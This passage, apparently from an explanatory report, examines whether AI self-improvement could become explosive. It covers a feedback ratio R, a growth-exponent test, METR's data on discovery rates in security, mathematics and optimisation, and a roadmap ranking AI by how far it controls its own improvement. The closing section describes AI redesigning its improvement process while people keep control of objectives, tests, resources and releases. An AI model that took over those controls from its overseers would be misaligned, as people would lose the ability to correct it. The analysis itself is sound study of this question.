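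Doubling the research budget would speed up progress in this model without necessarily changing *R*. *R* can also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary. If *R* is 1.2 and a development cycle takes half a year, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most about 20 percent per cycle, however many chips the company has. *R* can fall below 1 again as problems get harder, so a few generations of growing gains do not rule out a later ceiling. Measuring a single company may miss the feedback. If two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, the combined value is 1.2.

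Nobody has yet measured these quantities well enough to calculate *R*. Burtsev chose the values in the paper's scenarios to illustrate different outcomes.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that needs only records of capability over time. They suppose that capability *I* improves at a rate of at least

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*^*p*

Here *a* is a positive constant. As in the economists' growth model, capability that follows the equation exactly reaches infinity in finite time only if *p* is greater than 1. They suggest estimating *p* from how fast the rate of improvement rises with capability.

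This tests for an explosion, not a ceiling, because growth has no limit even when *p* is 0. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale, although Jafari and colleagues say it does not. Suppose a capability score of 100 is growing exponentially, so that *p* is 1. Adding 100 points to every score changes nothing about the system, but it raises the estimate of *p* at that moment to 2.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growing gains are not enough for an explosion of this kind, because the generations must also keep getting shorter. If every generation takes a year, successive gains of 10, 11 and 12.1 points produce exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

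### What the rate of discovery shows

Another approach is to count discoveries instead of modelling the self-improvement loop. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. It found that reports of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though the value of the new work was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though not every paper contains a discovery.

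The results on optimisation are the most relevant to self-improvement, because better algorithms can help build better AI systems. METR examined seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration in any. In one, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five recorded contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, its average since 2013.

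One of the seven has changed sharply since August. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known exponent of matrix multiplication by a total of only about 0.0024. OpenAI's result from October lowered it by a further 0.12, about fifty times as much. The flat curve in August was therefore poor evidence of what AI could do two months later.

METR suggests that some fields may have sped up more than others because people spent more on AI in those fields, the problems suit AI better, or the data is better. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would hide the acceleration most relevant to self-improvement. Whatever the reason, discovery rates show how useful AI has become to research, but not whether each system makes the next one better at research.

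### Levels of control

"The Last AI Built by Humans", a roadmap by 35 Chinese researchers, sorts AI systems into five levels by which decisions they make, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

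The researchers classified 491 papers, placing about three-quarters at Levels 1 and 2 and 29 (5.9 percent) at Level 5. Reaching Level 5 does not show that a system's improvement process got better, because a system can redesign that process and make it worse. Under the roadmap, people can also still set objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases at Level 5. A system could therefore reach the top of the scale while the dependence claim remained true.
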